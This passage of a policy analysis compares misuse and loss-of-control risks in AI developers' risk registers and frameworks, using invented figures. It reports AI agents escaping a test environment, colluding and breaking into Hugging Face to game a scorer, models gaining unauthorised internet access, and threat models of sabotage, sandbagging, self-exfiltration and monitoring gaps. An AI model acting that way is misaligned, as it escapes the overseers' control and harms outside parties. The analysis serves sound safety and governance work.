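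A company can also leave out the threshold for one kind of harm. The Forum reports growing agreement that frameworks should cover three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour by AI systems. It found that all its members' frameworks covered at least two of these. A framework that covered only weapons and cyberattacks would have no threshold for loss of control, but its misuse list could still look complete.

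### Staff, computing power and delay

Gates determine whether a model may go ahead, but not what the company should work on first when the model fails both. A company wouldn't need to compare the risks further if it could pay for every safeguard it needed and wait until the model passed, but most companies have too few specialists and too little time. The Forum notes that sorting risks by severity and scale helps organisations allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. A company can't do this across two lists without comparing the risks on one with those on the other.

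Splitting the budget evenly between the two lists implicitly ranks their harms. Suppose one more engineer on either list would reduce the likelihood of its worst entry by 1%. That would prevent 250 expected deaths a year from the pandemic on the misuse list, or 8,000 from E3 on the loss-of-control list. A company that accepted these estimates and kept the even split would be treating one death in a pandemic as at least as important as 32 deaths in a takeover.

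The company might have a better reason for an even split. It might distrust the takeover estimate, or think that an extra engineer would reduce E3's likelihood by only one thirty-second of 1%, in which case both uses of the engineer would save the same number of lives. Either view is reasonable, but readers can't infer from an even split which one the company holds.

The budget split also depends on how many lists there are. If the company moved cyberattacks from the misuse list into a list of their own and again divided the budget evenly, loss of control would get a third of the money instead of half, even though no risk had changed.

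Some safeguards lower the risk in one list and raise it in the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, since people can misuse an aligned system too. They think alignment methods without this side effect are possible in principle. Until developers have such methods, a company may have to decide whether to adopt a technique that makes both takeovers 10% less likely but the pandemic 10% more likely. In the illustrative register, the technique would prevent 80,000 expected deaths a year and add 2,500. The loss-of-control team would want to adopt it and the misuse team to reject it, so someone above both teams would have to compare the two harms.

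Shah and colleagues also needed a comparison to decide what their plan should cover. Besides misuse and misalignment, they identify mistakes, in which an AI system causes harm without knowing it. They left mistakes out largely because they expect severe harm from them to be much less likely, since ordinary engineering practices such as testing work well when there is no adversary. They also left out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems. They excluded these because a single developer can do little about them, a reason unrelated to their severity.

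### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. On 8 July, AI agents running on these models got out of the test environment and onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls this a "warning shot" and acknowledges that no human directed the agents' dangerous actions.

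Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, carried out an independent investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they looked for ways to cheat. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI later found that the attack did not improve their scores.

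METR's figures are approximate. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and some activity was missing from their data. They had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it.

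The incident was a cyberattack in its consequences, since intruders broke into a company and took credentials and data, but its cause was loss of control. It wasn't misuse, because OpenAI's staff wanted a test and not a break-in. It fits the broader definition of loss of control that a register needs. It doesn't fit the strict one, because OpenAI stopped the tests soon after discovering what was happening.

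Organisations classified the OpenAI incident both as a security matter and as a loss of control. In its first public statement, published on 21 July under the label "Security", OpenAI (2026) called it a security incident. Two weeks later the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), which places three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. OpenAI's full technical report has one chapter on lessons for security and another on lessons for alignment.

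The classification affected how staff responded. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents and gaining internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to similar activity, but according to the OpenAI technical report, the on-call staff saw no need to stop the test. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, the security team removed the access the agents had gained, and testing resumed on 7 July. The leaders of that response didn't know about the agents' message board or understand why it mattered. They had fixed the known security flaws, but the agents still tended to look for new ones and got into Hugging Face's systems within a week.

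This doesn't prove that separate registers cause such failures, since a company with a single register could have missed the same warnings if its staff had not passed them on. But a team that records an event only as a security problem has little reason to ask why the agents behaved as they did. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers warned that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

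OpenAI also drew on the same resources for both kinds of remedy. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and used more computing power to monitor the models' written reasoning. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported a two-week pause in some training of models intended for release, and in late August OpenAI's largest planned training run of this type was still on hold. The delay gave the company time to improve both security and alignment, so attributing all of it to either register would overstate how much that register's safeguards slowed training.

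### Counting an event twice or not at all

A company that keeps two registers can easily enter the same event in both. If its security team recorded a break-in like the one at Hugging Face as a $10 million cyberattack and its alignment team recorded it as a $10 million loss of control, the combined total would be two events and $20 million in damage.

The error can be much larger for rare events. Suppose the AI system in E3 kills everyone with an engineered pathogen. The biosecurity team might reasonably include this in its estimate of deaths from engineered disease. The misuse total would then rise from 25,025 expected deaths a year to 825,025. Adding the two lists would give 1,625,025, although the correct total is 825,025.

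The teams could also make the opposite mistake and both leave E3 out, the biosecurity team because no human attacker is involved and the alignment team because the harm is biological. The combined total would then fall to 25,025. Two companies facing the same risks could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of 65 only because their teams drew the boundary differently.

The Forum's three areas make both mistakes more likely because they mix causes with consequences. The weapons and cyberattack areas are defined by what happens, but the autonomous behaviour area is defined by who or what does it, so an AI system that carries out a cyberattack on its own fits two of them.

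### Filing by cause and tagging by consequence

A company can avoid most double counting by filing each event according to what started it, then adding tags for the type of harm and anything else another team needs to know. Chin's model of how AI risks develop helps because it separates the hazard (such as an AI model's knowledge of biology), the event (such as the release of a pathogen) and the consequence (such as mass deaths). Chin also describes each risk by whether anyone intended it and whether it comes from humans, AI systems or both, which is the information a company needs to file events this way.

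| Event | What started it | List | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses AI to shut down a hospital's computers | A person who wants the harm | Misuse | Cyber |
| AI agents break out of a test and into another company | AI systems acting outside human direction | Loss of control | Cyber |
| An AI system releases a pathogen in order to take power | An AI system acting outside human direction | Loss of control | Biological, takeover |
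| A person deliberately releases an agent that nobody can stop | A person who wants the harm | Misuse | Loss of control |
| A misaligned AI system recruits a criminal to help copy its weights out of the company | An AI system acting outside human direction | Loss of control | Misuse, stolen weights |

The last event in the table is an example from Shah and colleagues, who stress that their risk areas overlap. For mixed cases, they recommend mainly combining the safeguards from each area. The tags make this practical. For example, an agent that someone releases deliberately belongs on the misuse list, but the misuse team may not know how to stop it, so the company uses the tag to bring in the alignment team as well. Each event still has one owner and counts only once in the totals.

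The cause of an incident may not be clear at first. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. Until then, Hugging Face knew it had been broken into but could not be sure who or what was ultimately responsible. A company should be able to move an entry to the other register when it learns more, and should record the move so that the event doesn't remain in both.

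Filing by cause doesn't account for conditions that make several entries more likely at once, such as the theft of a model's weights. A criminal who steals the weights can remove the model's safeguards and use it to plan an attack, and the company can't shut down a copy running on someone else's computers. The company should estimate the probability of theft once, in an entry that both lists refer to, and then estimate how much a theft would raise the likelihood of each event.

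Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 1%. If a theft happens, the chance of the pandemic that year is 10% and the chance of E3 is 0.2%. These numbers, like the rest of the register, are invented. Theft then accounts for 0.1 percentage points of the pandemic's 0.5% likelihood (1% × 10%) and 0.002 percentage points of E3's 0.01% (1% × 0.2%). Making theft impossible would prevent nearly 5,000 expected deaths a year on the misuse list and about 150,000 on the loss-of-control list. A misuse team that considered only its own list would count only about 3% of the benefit and might reject a safeguard that was well worth its cost.

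A model's abilities are another shared cause, since a model that is good at breaking into computers is dangerous both when a criminal uses it and when it acts alone. One capability test can therefore trigger safeguards for both lists. OpenAI's framework does this for cyber risk, as Nolan (2026) explains in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* But in an earlier dispute, OpenAI argued that the safeguards against misalignment apply only if a model can also work independently for long periods. A company that uses one test for both lists needs to state which safeguards the test triggers.

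Safeguards can be shared too. OpenAI ran the July tests without its normal product instructions and software. When it later ran a similar test with ChatGPT's instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100. If both teams claimed the full reduction, the company would overestimate how much protection its spending had bought.

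### The illustrative register in two lists

Filing by cause puts the five invented entries in these lists:

| List | Entry | Likelihood per year | Expected deaths per year | Expected direct loss per year | Tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | E2: pandemic | 0.5% | 25,000 | $25 billion | Biological |
| Misuse | E1: ransomware wave | 50% | 25 | $2.5 billion | Cyber |
| Loss of control | E3: takeover that kills everyone | 0.01% | 800,000 | $10 billion | Takeover, extinction |
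| Loss of control | E4: takeover without deaths | 0.01% | 0 | $5 million | Takeover |
| Loss of control | E5: contained breakout | 90% | 0 | $9 million | Cyber |

The misuse list is easy to rank. The pandemic has 1,000 times the expected deaths of the ransomware wave and ten times the expected direct loss, so it comes first whatever value the company puts on a life. Separate lists work well for this kind of comparison.

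Even with separate lists, E4 has a smaller expected loss than the contained breakout, so the loss-of-control team needs its own scale for how hard it would be for people to regain control.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* shows that such scales are possible. It lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against a user's intentions, and scores each for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it did to hide this. Neither score depends on deaths or financial losses. But a severity score alone can't rank E4 against E5, because E5 is 9,000 times as likely. The team would have to weigh a rare permanent loss against a frequent temporary one, or set a separate limit for each.

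Keeping E5 beside the takeovers has a practical advantage. E5 closely resembles what happened at Hugging Face, and a breakout of that kind can reveal which safeguards fail before a more capable system tests them. In tests after the incident, OpenAI found that its current system for monitoring the models' reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI had not been running that kind of monitoring on those evaluations. A team responsible for takeover risk would have good reason to act on that finding, even though E5 causes no deaths and comparatively little damage.

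## How AI developers rate the two kinds of risk

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rates misuse and loss of control side by side and in the same words. It publishes the ratings in Risk Reports, which it expects to issue every three to six months. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI mostly set separate thresholds for the two risks, though some apply one definition of severe harm to all their thresholds.

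### Anthropic's four ratings

Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026. It covers all the company's models, including those only its staff use, but only the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For each risk, Anthropic assesses how much its models add to the danger from other developers, and how great the danger would be if every developer had similar models and practices.

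Two of the four risks are misuse. In one, individuals or small groups with limited resources use AI to make known chemical or biological weapons. In the other, a better-funded team develops a new weapon that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

The third risk is sabotage, in which an AI system working inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, making a later catastrophe more likely. It might, for example, alter the results of safety research. The fourth is automated research, in which AI dramatically speeds up technical progress. This could lead to either kind of harm. People who control the research could upset the balance of power between countries, and an AI system with dangerous goals could use the new technology against people.

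| Risk | Kind of harm | Rating in February 2026 | Rating in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Misuse | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Misuse | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage, renamed "misalignment in high-stakes settings" | Loss of control | Very low but not negligible | Low |
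| Automated research | Either | Very low | Low, with less confidence than before |

In February, new types of weapon had the highest rating of the four risks. By August, all four were rated "low".

Loss of control is a fairly recent addition to this kind of assessment. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) explain in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's safety policy had until then come into force mainly to address misuse. They rate the risk from misaligned actions as very low but "not fully negligible". In an April 2026 update for its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". This awkward wording suggests that the scale has too few levels, since it had no suitable term between "very low" and "low".

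The August rating isn't directly comparable with the February one. In February, sabotage included innocent mistakes an AI system makes in high-stakes work. In August, Anthropic excluded honest mistakes and considered only misaligned behaviour. The rating rose even though it covered fewer events, so the rise is more significant than it looks.

Anthropic gives two reasons for including sabotage. First, the possible impact is close to that of the worst risks it considers, and the threat is at least plausible once AI systems are about as capable as its own research scientists. Second, it expects early work on sabotage to give it practice for later problems. That is a sensible reason to study sabotage, but it has nothing to do with how large the risk is, so a risk's inclusion in the table doesn't by itself mean that it is larger than those left out.

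### Measuring sabotage by the catastrophes it makes likelier

Sabotage is hard to place in a register because the act itself may do little damage. For example, an AI system could insert a hidden flaw in a safety test without causing any immediate deaths. Anthropic addresses this in two footnotes to the February report. It prioritises sabotage that would make a global catastrophe at least 50% more likely, relative to its existing likelihood. It reasons that a 50% rise has about half the expected harm of the catastrophe risk itself.

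If a catastrophe has probability *p* and harm *H*, its expected harm is *p* × *H*. A 50% rise makes this 1.5 × *p* × *H*, so the sabotage has added half of the original expected harm.

In the illustrative register, the takeover that kills everyone (E3) has a likelihood of 0.01% a year and 800,000 expected deaths. Sabotage that raised the likelihood to 0.015% would add 400,000 expected deaths for each year that the rise lasted. An assessor has to multiply this by the chance that the sabotage happens. If that chance were 1%, the result would be 4,000 expected deaths, well below the 25,000 for the pandemic (E2). The two figures would be equal if the chance of sabotage were 1 in 16.

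This method doesn't need a unit of harm. If sabotage makes the takeover without deaths (E4) 50% more likely, it adds half of E4's expected harm, whatever value people place on self-government. But the method compares sabotage only with the catastrophes that sabotage makes more likely. To rank sabotage against an engineered pandemic, an assessor still has to compare E4 with the pandemic.

The method can also count the same harm twice. If the 0.01% estimate for E3 already includes takeovers that earlier sabotage made possible, a separate row for sabotage repeats part of E3. As with the theft of a model's weights, the assessor should record sabotage once, as a shared cause.

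### The formula in the August report

For the August report, Anthropic defined misalignment risk much more formally, as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would consider it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to Anthropic's written principles for its models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, examines this definition in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

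Anthropic divides misalignment into three groups: misalignment it already knows about, unknown severe misalignment that appears across a wide range of situations, and unknown severe misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The expected harm from each group is:

probability that the misalignment exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm that safeguards don't prevent

Anthropic then argues for a rating of most of these terms.

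| Misalignment | Probability that it exists | Harm if it exists | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and severe, in many situations | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and severe, in particular situations | Low, when combined with harm | Rated together with probability | Low |

This is the expected-harm method with words in place of numbers. Anthropic admits that it has already seen misaligned behaviour, so for known misalignment it has to argue that the harm is small or preventable. But nobody can work out whether "very low" times "somewhat low" is higher or lower than "high" times "low" times "low" without knowing what range each word covers.

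The two terms are also correlated, because both depend on Anthropic's central claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason or act in ways that its tests and monitoring would miss. If that claim is wrong, severe misalignment is more likely to exist unnoticed, and safeguards are less likely to prevent the harm. If both terms were ten times higher than Anthropic believes, their product would be 100 times higher. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about covert capabilities and that several of its other claims would then fail too.

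Two more kinds of risk fall outside the three groups, and Anthropic rated both as low. One is misalignment that somebody causes on purpose, for instance by tampering with training data. The other is harm by a route other than the eight Anthropic examined. Those eight include an AI system quietly underperforming on safety research, hiding weaknesses in code for later models to use, and copying itself out of the company.

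Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported an overall rating of "very low". It chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain, as Axios reports in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that "very low" was never really available, because if deliberately caused misalignment alone is a low risk, the total must be at least low. This holds only if "low" means the same for one risk as for the total, but a reader has no reason to assume otherwise.

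### Objections to the misalignment and research ratings

Mowshowitz welcomes the reports and gives Anthropic credit for disclosing embarrassing mistakes. But reading them left him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better arguments. He would be inclined to call misalignment risk "medium".

His most persuasive objection concerns monitoring. Much of Anthropic's case is that it would notice if its models were seriously misaligned. But the company failed to notice that its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 evaluation runs. In three incidents during those runs, the models broke into real systems. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to do a large review of past runs. A company that missed this for months can't treat the absence of warnings as strong evidence that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's monitoring has improved since,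 but the August report describes gaps that a sufficiently aware AI system could in principle predict.

He also considers the threat model too narrow, because it concentrates on AI systems that mean to do damage. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the harm was a by-product of agents trying to get good scores. He does not accept that dealing with eight known routes is much evidence about routes nobody has thought of. This second objection is hard for any developer to answer, because a list of failures can always be incomplete. Still, giving unlisted failures a rough rating, as Anthropic did, is better than leaving them out of the register.

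METR (2026) examined the February rating for automated research and agreed that the risk was very low, but found the evidence in the report inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate the work completely.

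METR agreed with the rating because its own tests suggested that the model, Claude Opus 4.6, couldn't do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic then revised the section, but METR's updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still concluded that the report didn't adequately support its rating.

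So the rating was probably right, but a reader couldn't have known this from the report. This matters more for loss of control than for most risks, since much of the evidence is inside the company. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the AI governance research centre GovAI, values the reports for their transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, but according to Mowshowitz it hadn't done so for the August one.

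Anthropic has answered some criticism by narrowing its claims. After the April update on Mythos Preview, a critic objected that the company seemed to promise it could keep risk low in future, although many of its staff doubt that anyone could if far more powerful systems arrive within five years. Anthropic replied that the disputed sentence had a narrower meaning, and in the document's change log it limits what it claims about future risk. The August rating likewise applies only to present models, including an internal one called "Model 2", so it can't guide decisions about safeguards that take years to develop.

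### How a missing filter changed the weapons rating

In August, Anthropic also revised its published February rating for known types of weapon, saying it should have been "low" instead of "very low". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity readers, attributes the revision to an eleven-month gap in the company's filters.

Anthropic uses separate AI models, called classifiers, to block requests for help with dangerous biology. Contractors who rated answers from Anthropic's models were using a route labelled "internal" that the classifiers didn't cover. About 50,000 people exchanged 133 million messages with those models through this route. Anthropic worried mainly that similar gaps might exist, and less that one of these people had built a weapon.

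The February rating was wrong because it assumed that a safeguard was working everywhere. The models hadn't changed and, as far as Anthropic knew, no one had attempted an attack. A register should therefore record which safeguards each rating depends on and when someone last checked them, so that the owner can update the rating as soon as one fails. The same applies to misalignment ratings, which depend on monitoring.

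### The odds behind "low" for new weapons

The August report is more specific about new types of weapon than about anything else. Anthropic breaks the risk into three steps and, as Mowshowitz reports, gives a range for each:

- The chance that a given group tries to develop such a weapon is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that an attempt produces something much worse than COVID-19 is 1% to 10%.
- The chance that someone then uses or accidentally releases it is 5% to 20% per decade.

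Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per decade for a single group. With ten groups, the range would be 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50, which matches the low and high estimates that Mowshowitz quotes from the report. The high estimate is about 0.2% a year.

Mowshowitz thinks several of these figures are too low, because large states have often attempted such programmes and dangerous pathogens have escaped by accident. He also objects to presenting 1 in 50 as a high estimate when the threat is so uncertain. The number of groups matters as much as any of the three steps, since doubling it roughly doubles the result. If AI makes development easier, it may raise both the number of groups that try and the share that succeed, and the two effects would multiply.

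We can convert the range to dollars using the $14.4 trillion that Stix and colleagues assign to a pandemic about as costly as COVID-19. Anthropic expects a new weapon to do at least ten times as much damage, or $144 trillion. The expected loss is then between about $720 million and $288 billion a year. The pandemic in the illustrative register, at $25 billion in direct losses, is well inside that range, and an event with a thirtieth of its expected loss would also fall within it.

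Giving numbers is still useful, even when the range is this wide. Because Anthropic published its steps, Mowshowitz could say which ones he disputed, and anyone can see how much changing them would change the answer. The range also shows that "low, with substantial uncertainty" can cover a 400-fold difference in expected harm.

### Whether "low" means the same for each risk

Anthropic's ratings look comparable because they use the same words. In practice, "low" summarises a different kind of evidence for each risk.

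The risk rating for misalignment is a judgement about expected harm after safeguards. For weapons, the rating depends on how likely people are to attempt an attack, how much the model would help them and whether the filters would stop them. For automated research, it mainly means that models haven't reached a certain level of ability. Anthropic said its staff had no consensus on the likelihood of harm from automated research, so that rating can't be a probability they agreed on.

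The main evidence on automated research concerned whether AI could replace Anthropic's researchers. In one test, models try to find the causes of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test is a reasonable way to track ability, but we can infer little from a score of 62.8% about how much harm would follow at 85%.

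Mowshowitz notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition, which leaves the conclusion partly a matter of impression. If Anthropic's assessors used these words for the illustrative register, they could reasonably call both the pandemic, with a likelihood of 0.5% a year, and E3, with a likelihood of 0.01%, "low", even though E3 has 32 times as many expected deaths. They could also call E4 "low", but its rank relative to the pandemic would still depend entirely on the value placed on self-government.

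The lack of a common meaning also prevents readers from checking Anthropic's overall conclusion. In February the company said that its development and deployment of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and its position let it do several potentially beneficial things. It reached the same conclusion in August. To check this, readers would need to add up the risks and compare the total with the benefits, but four ratings in words can't be added. Mowshowitz sees some merit in the benefits Anthropic lists, such as sharing information and supporting safety laws, but says the company can't be objective about whether it should keep going.

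Anthropic could fix much of this by attaching a numerical range to each rating. It might say that "low" means between 10 and 10,000 expected deaths a year from its models, and give a separate range for the chance of permanent disempowerment. The ranges would be rough, and critics would attack them. But Anthropic already has to make these judgements to choose between "low" and "very low", and the ranges would let readers check whether it makes them consistently.

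### Anthropic's thresholds for each risk

The Risk Reports are part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect in July. The policy uses one broad meaning of "catastrophic risk" throughout, but sets a separate threshold, safeguards and standard of proof for each of the four risks.

A model meets the threshold for new weapons if it could replace the few specialists whose expertise is now the main barrier. Anthropic (2026) says it revised this threshold in May to fit the threat better, but Mowshowitz worries that it now covers only one way AI could help. A model meets the threshold for misalignment if people rely on it heavily and it has enough access and independence to plausibly carry out sabotage.

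A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, fitting two years' progress into one. If computing power and better methods normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Anthropic is most concerned about much faster growth, by a factor of between a thousand and ten billion in a year, so it treats doubling as an early warning rather than the harm itself.

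At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument for safety. For weapons, they should show that users won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For misalignment, they should show that AI systems won't carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a catastrophe. For automated research, they should make both arguments and give evidence that even employees with the highest levels of access, including the chief executive, couldn't misuse the models.

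These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow them if its competitors don't. It argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. This argument, like the case for measuring marginal risk, is weaker for loss of control than for misuse.

The policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the August report has no chapter on them. Mowshowitz understands the argument that such attacks aren't catastrophic enough by themselves but thinks Anthropic should cover them anyway. Anthropic raised its misalignment rating because of cybersecurity incidents, so it counts break-ins at companies by AI systems as evidence about loss of control, but it has no rating for criminals who use AI to do the same. In the illustrative register, the contained breakout (E5) would inform one of Anthropic's ratings,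 while the ransomware wave (E1) would inform none.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition applies to every category, so OpenAI has a common minimum for severity that Anthropic lacks.

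The framework tracks three kinds of ability separately: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. In each category, a model is rated "High" if it could increase existing dangers of severe harm and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a High model and while developing a Critical one. A Critical rating in cyber doesn't imply the same expected harm as a Critical rating in self-improvement.

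In OpenAI's framework, AI self-improvement is the category closest to loss of control. One way for a model to reach the Critical threshold is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that comparable progress took in 2024, and to sustain this for several months. Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal pace, so a model could cross it well before OpenAI's. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lists several abilities that bear more directly on loss of control, such as copying itself and undermining safeguards, as research subjects without the same thresholds.

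Read literally, OpenAI's definition of severe harm covers the pandemic and E3 but not E4, because a permanent takeover that killed nobody and cost $50 billion would fall below the thresholds for both deaths and damage. E4 would count under Anthropic's broader wording, since the permanent loss of human power surely destabilises global systems. OpenAI's definition is more precise and therefore easier to apply, but OpenAI would need to add loss of human control as a third criterion to cover E4.

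The cyber category works better across both kinds of harm because it concerns what a model can do, regardless of who directs it. In September 2026 OpenAI classed its Astra model as the first to reach Critical in cyber. The New Indian Express reports in *OpenAI to launch Astra with tougher safeguards after rogue agent incident* that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI added safeguards against both misuse and unauthorised action by the model.

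Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting the framework after the incident, and that new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power required. OpenAI's later account of its practice, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review at each of three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release. While a model is in training and its alignment is less certain, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring it. As the model gains wider access, alignment and controls on the finished product become more important.

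These reviews are gates like those in parallel registers, so OpenAI can hold back a model for either reason without ranking the two. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, because meeting the company's safety standards required more time.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets separate "critical capability levels" for misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation), AI research and misalignment. At these levels, a model could cause severe harm unless extra safeguards are in place.

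Google DeepMind's tests for misuse and misalignment place the burden of proof differently. A model reaches a misuse level if it would help attackers enough to add expected harm on a severe scale. It reaches the first misalignment level if the company can't rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control. An assessor who didn't know whether a model had these capabilities would therefore apply extra safeguards for misalignment but not necessarily for misuse. This is a sensible way to allow for weak evidence on loss of control, because a lack of data leads to more caution instead of a lower rank. But it also means that levels in the two categories aren't equivalent.

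Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible. Meta would stop developing a model that would uniquely enable one of these outcomes, and would not release one that would help significantly without being enough on its own. The method could have covered any kind of harm, but the 2025 version included only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Loss of control had no category of its own, so E4 could not have entered the assessment.

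xAI's framework of August 2025 covered both malicious use and loss of control, with a numerical limit for each. For malicious use, a model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for restricted information, such as help with weapons. For loss of control, it should lie in fewer than half the cases in a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to state things they don't believe.

Numerical limits are easier to check than most of the wording in these documents. But both numbers are test scores, not estimates of harm. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and nobody has shown how that rate relates to the chance of a takeover. The 5% limit on restricted answers has the same weakness, because one correct answer given to a skilled attacker could do more damage than hundreds given to people who can't use them.

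xAI also set a lower bar than OpenAI for catastrophic misuse, at more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. The ransomware wave costs $5 billion, so if it were a terrorist attack on hospitals, xAI would count it as catastrophic and OpenAI would not call it severe. The same event can therefore be a priority at one company and fall below the threshold at another.

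| Developer | What both kinds of harm share | What is separate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A broad meaning of catastrophic risk, and the same words for ratings | Thresholds, safeguards and standards of proof for four risks |
| OpenAI (2025 framework) | A numerical definition of severe harm, and two named levels | Three categories of ability, with others left to research |
| Google DeepMind (2025 framework) | The idea of capability levels linked to severe harm | Different tests for misuse, AI research and misalignment |
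| Meta (2025 framework) | One method based on catastrophic outcomes | Cyber and weapons only, with no category for loss of control |
| xAI (2025 framework) | Numerical limits on test scores | A different test for each kind of harm |

The approaches of all five developers most closely resemble parallel registers. The developers use the idea of expected harm to explain why an ability is dangerous, but none of their documents sets a rate for trading misuse against loss of control or gives existential outcomes absolute priority. Anthropic classes both an existential threat and a new pandemic as "catastrophic" and accepts some risk of each in exchange for the benefits it expects.

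### An outside assessment of twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* compares twelve companies' frameworks with practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The evaluators scored each framework on 65 criteria, grouped into risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would have scored 52%.

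Companies scored under 25% on risk tolerance, which is how much risk they are prepared to accept. The evaluators wanted each company to state its tolerance as a likelihood and severity of harm. Most gave a capability threshold instead, which specifies when the company will act but not how much risk it will accept afterwards. Two companies could have the same threshold for biological weapons and accept very different numbers of expected deaths.

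The evaluators also found the measures against loss of control weak. This may be partly because developers can test a misuse filter more easily than they can show that a model is aligned. But a company can still say what evidence of alignment it would accept and what it would do without that evidence.

The scores measure what companies had written down by late 2025, not how safe their models were. A company could score well while ignoring its own framework, or take precautions it never published. The assessment also predates Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic has since published odds for new weapons, but its policy still describes acceptable risk in words, such as users not becoming "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm.

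## How laws and government risk registers combine the two

AI developers haven't adopted a common scale for misuse and loss-of-control harms, but a law could impose one. The EU's rules come closest, because they require each company to assess its overall risk as well as each separate risk, but they let the company choose the method. California applies a single threshold of deaths and damage to both misuse and loss of control. National risk registers, which governments use to plan for floods, pandemics and attacks, put very different disasters on one scale, although nobody designed those scales for an AI takeover.

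### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, as DigiCon's *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* notes. The definition leaves the method of combining them open, so a company could multiply the two, put them in a matrix or describe the result in words.

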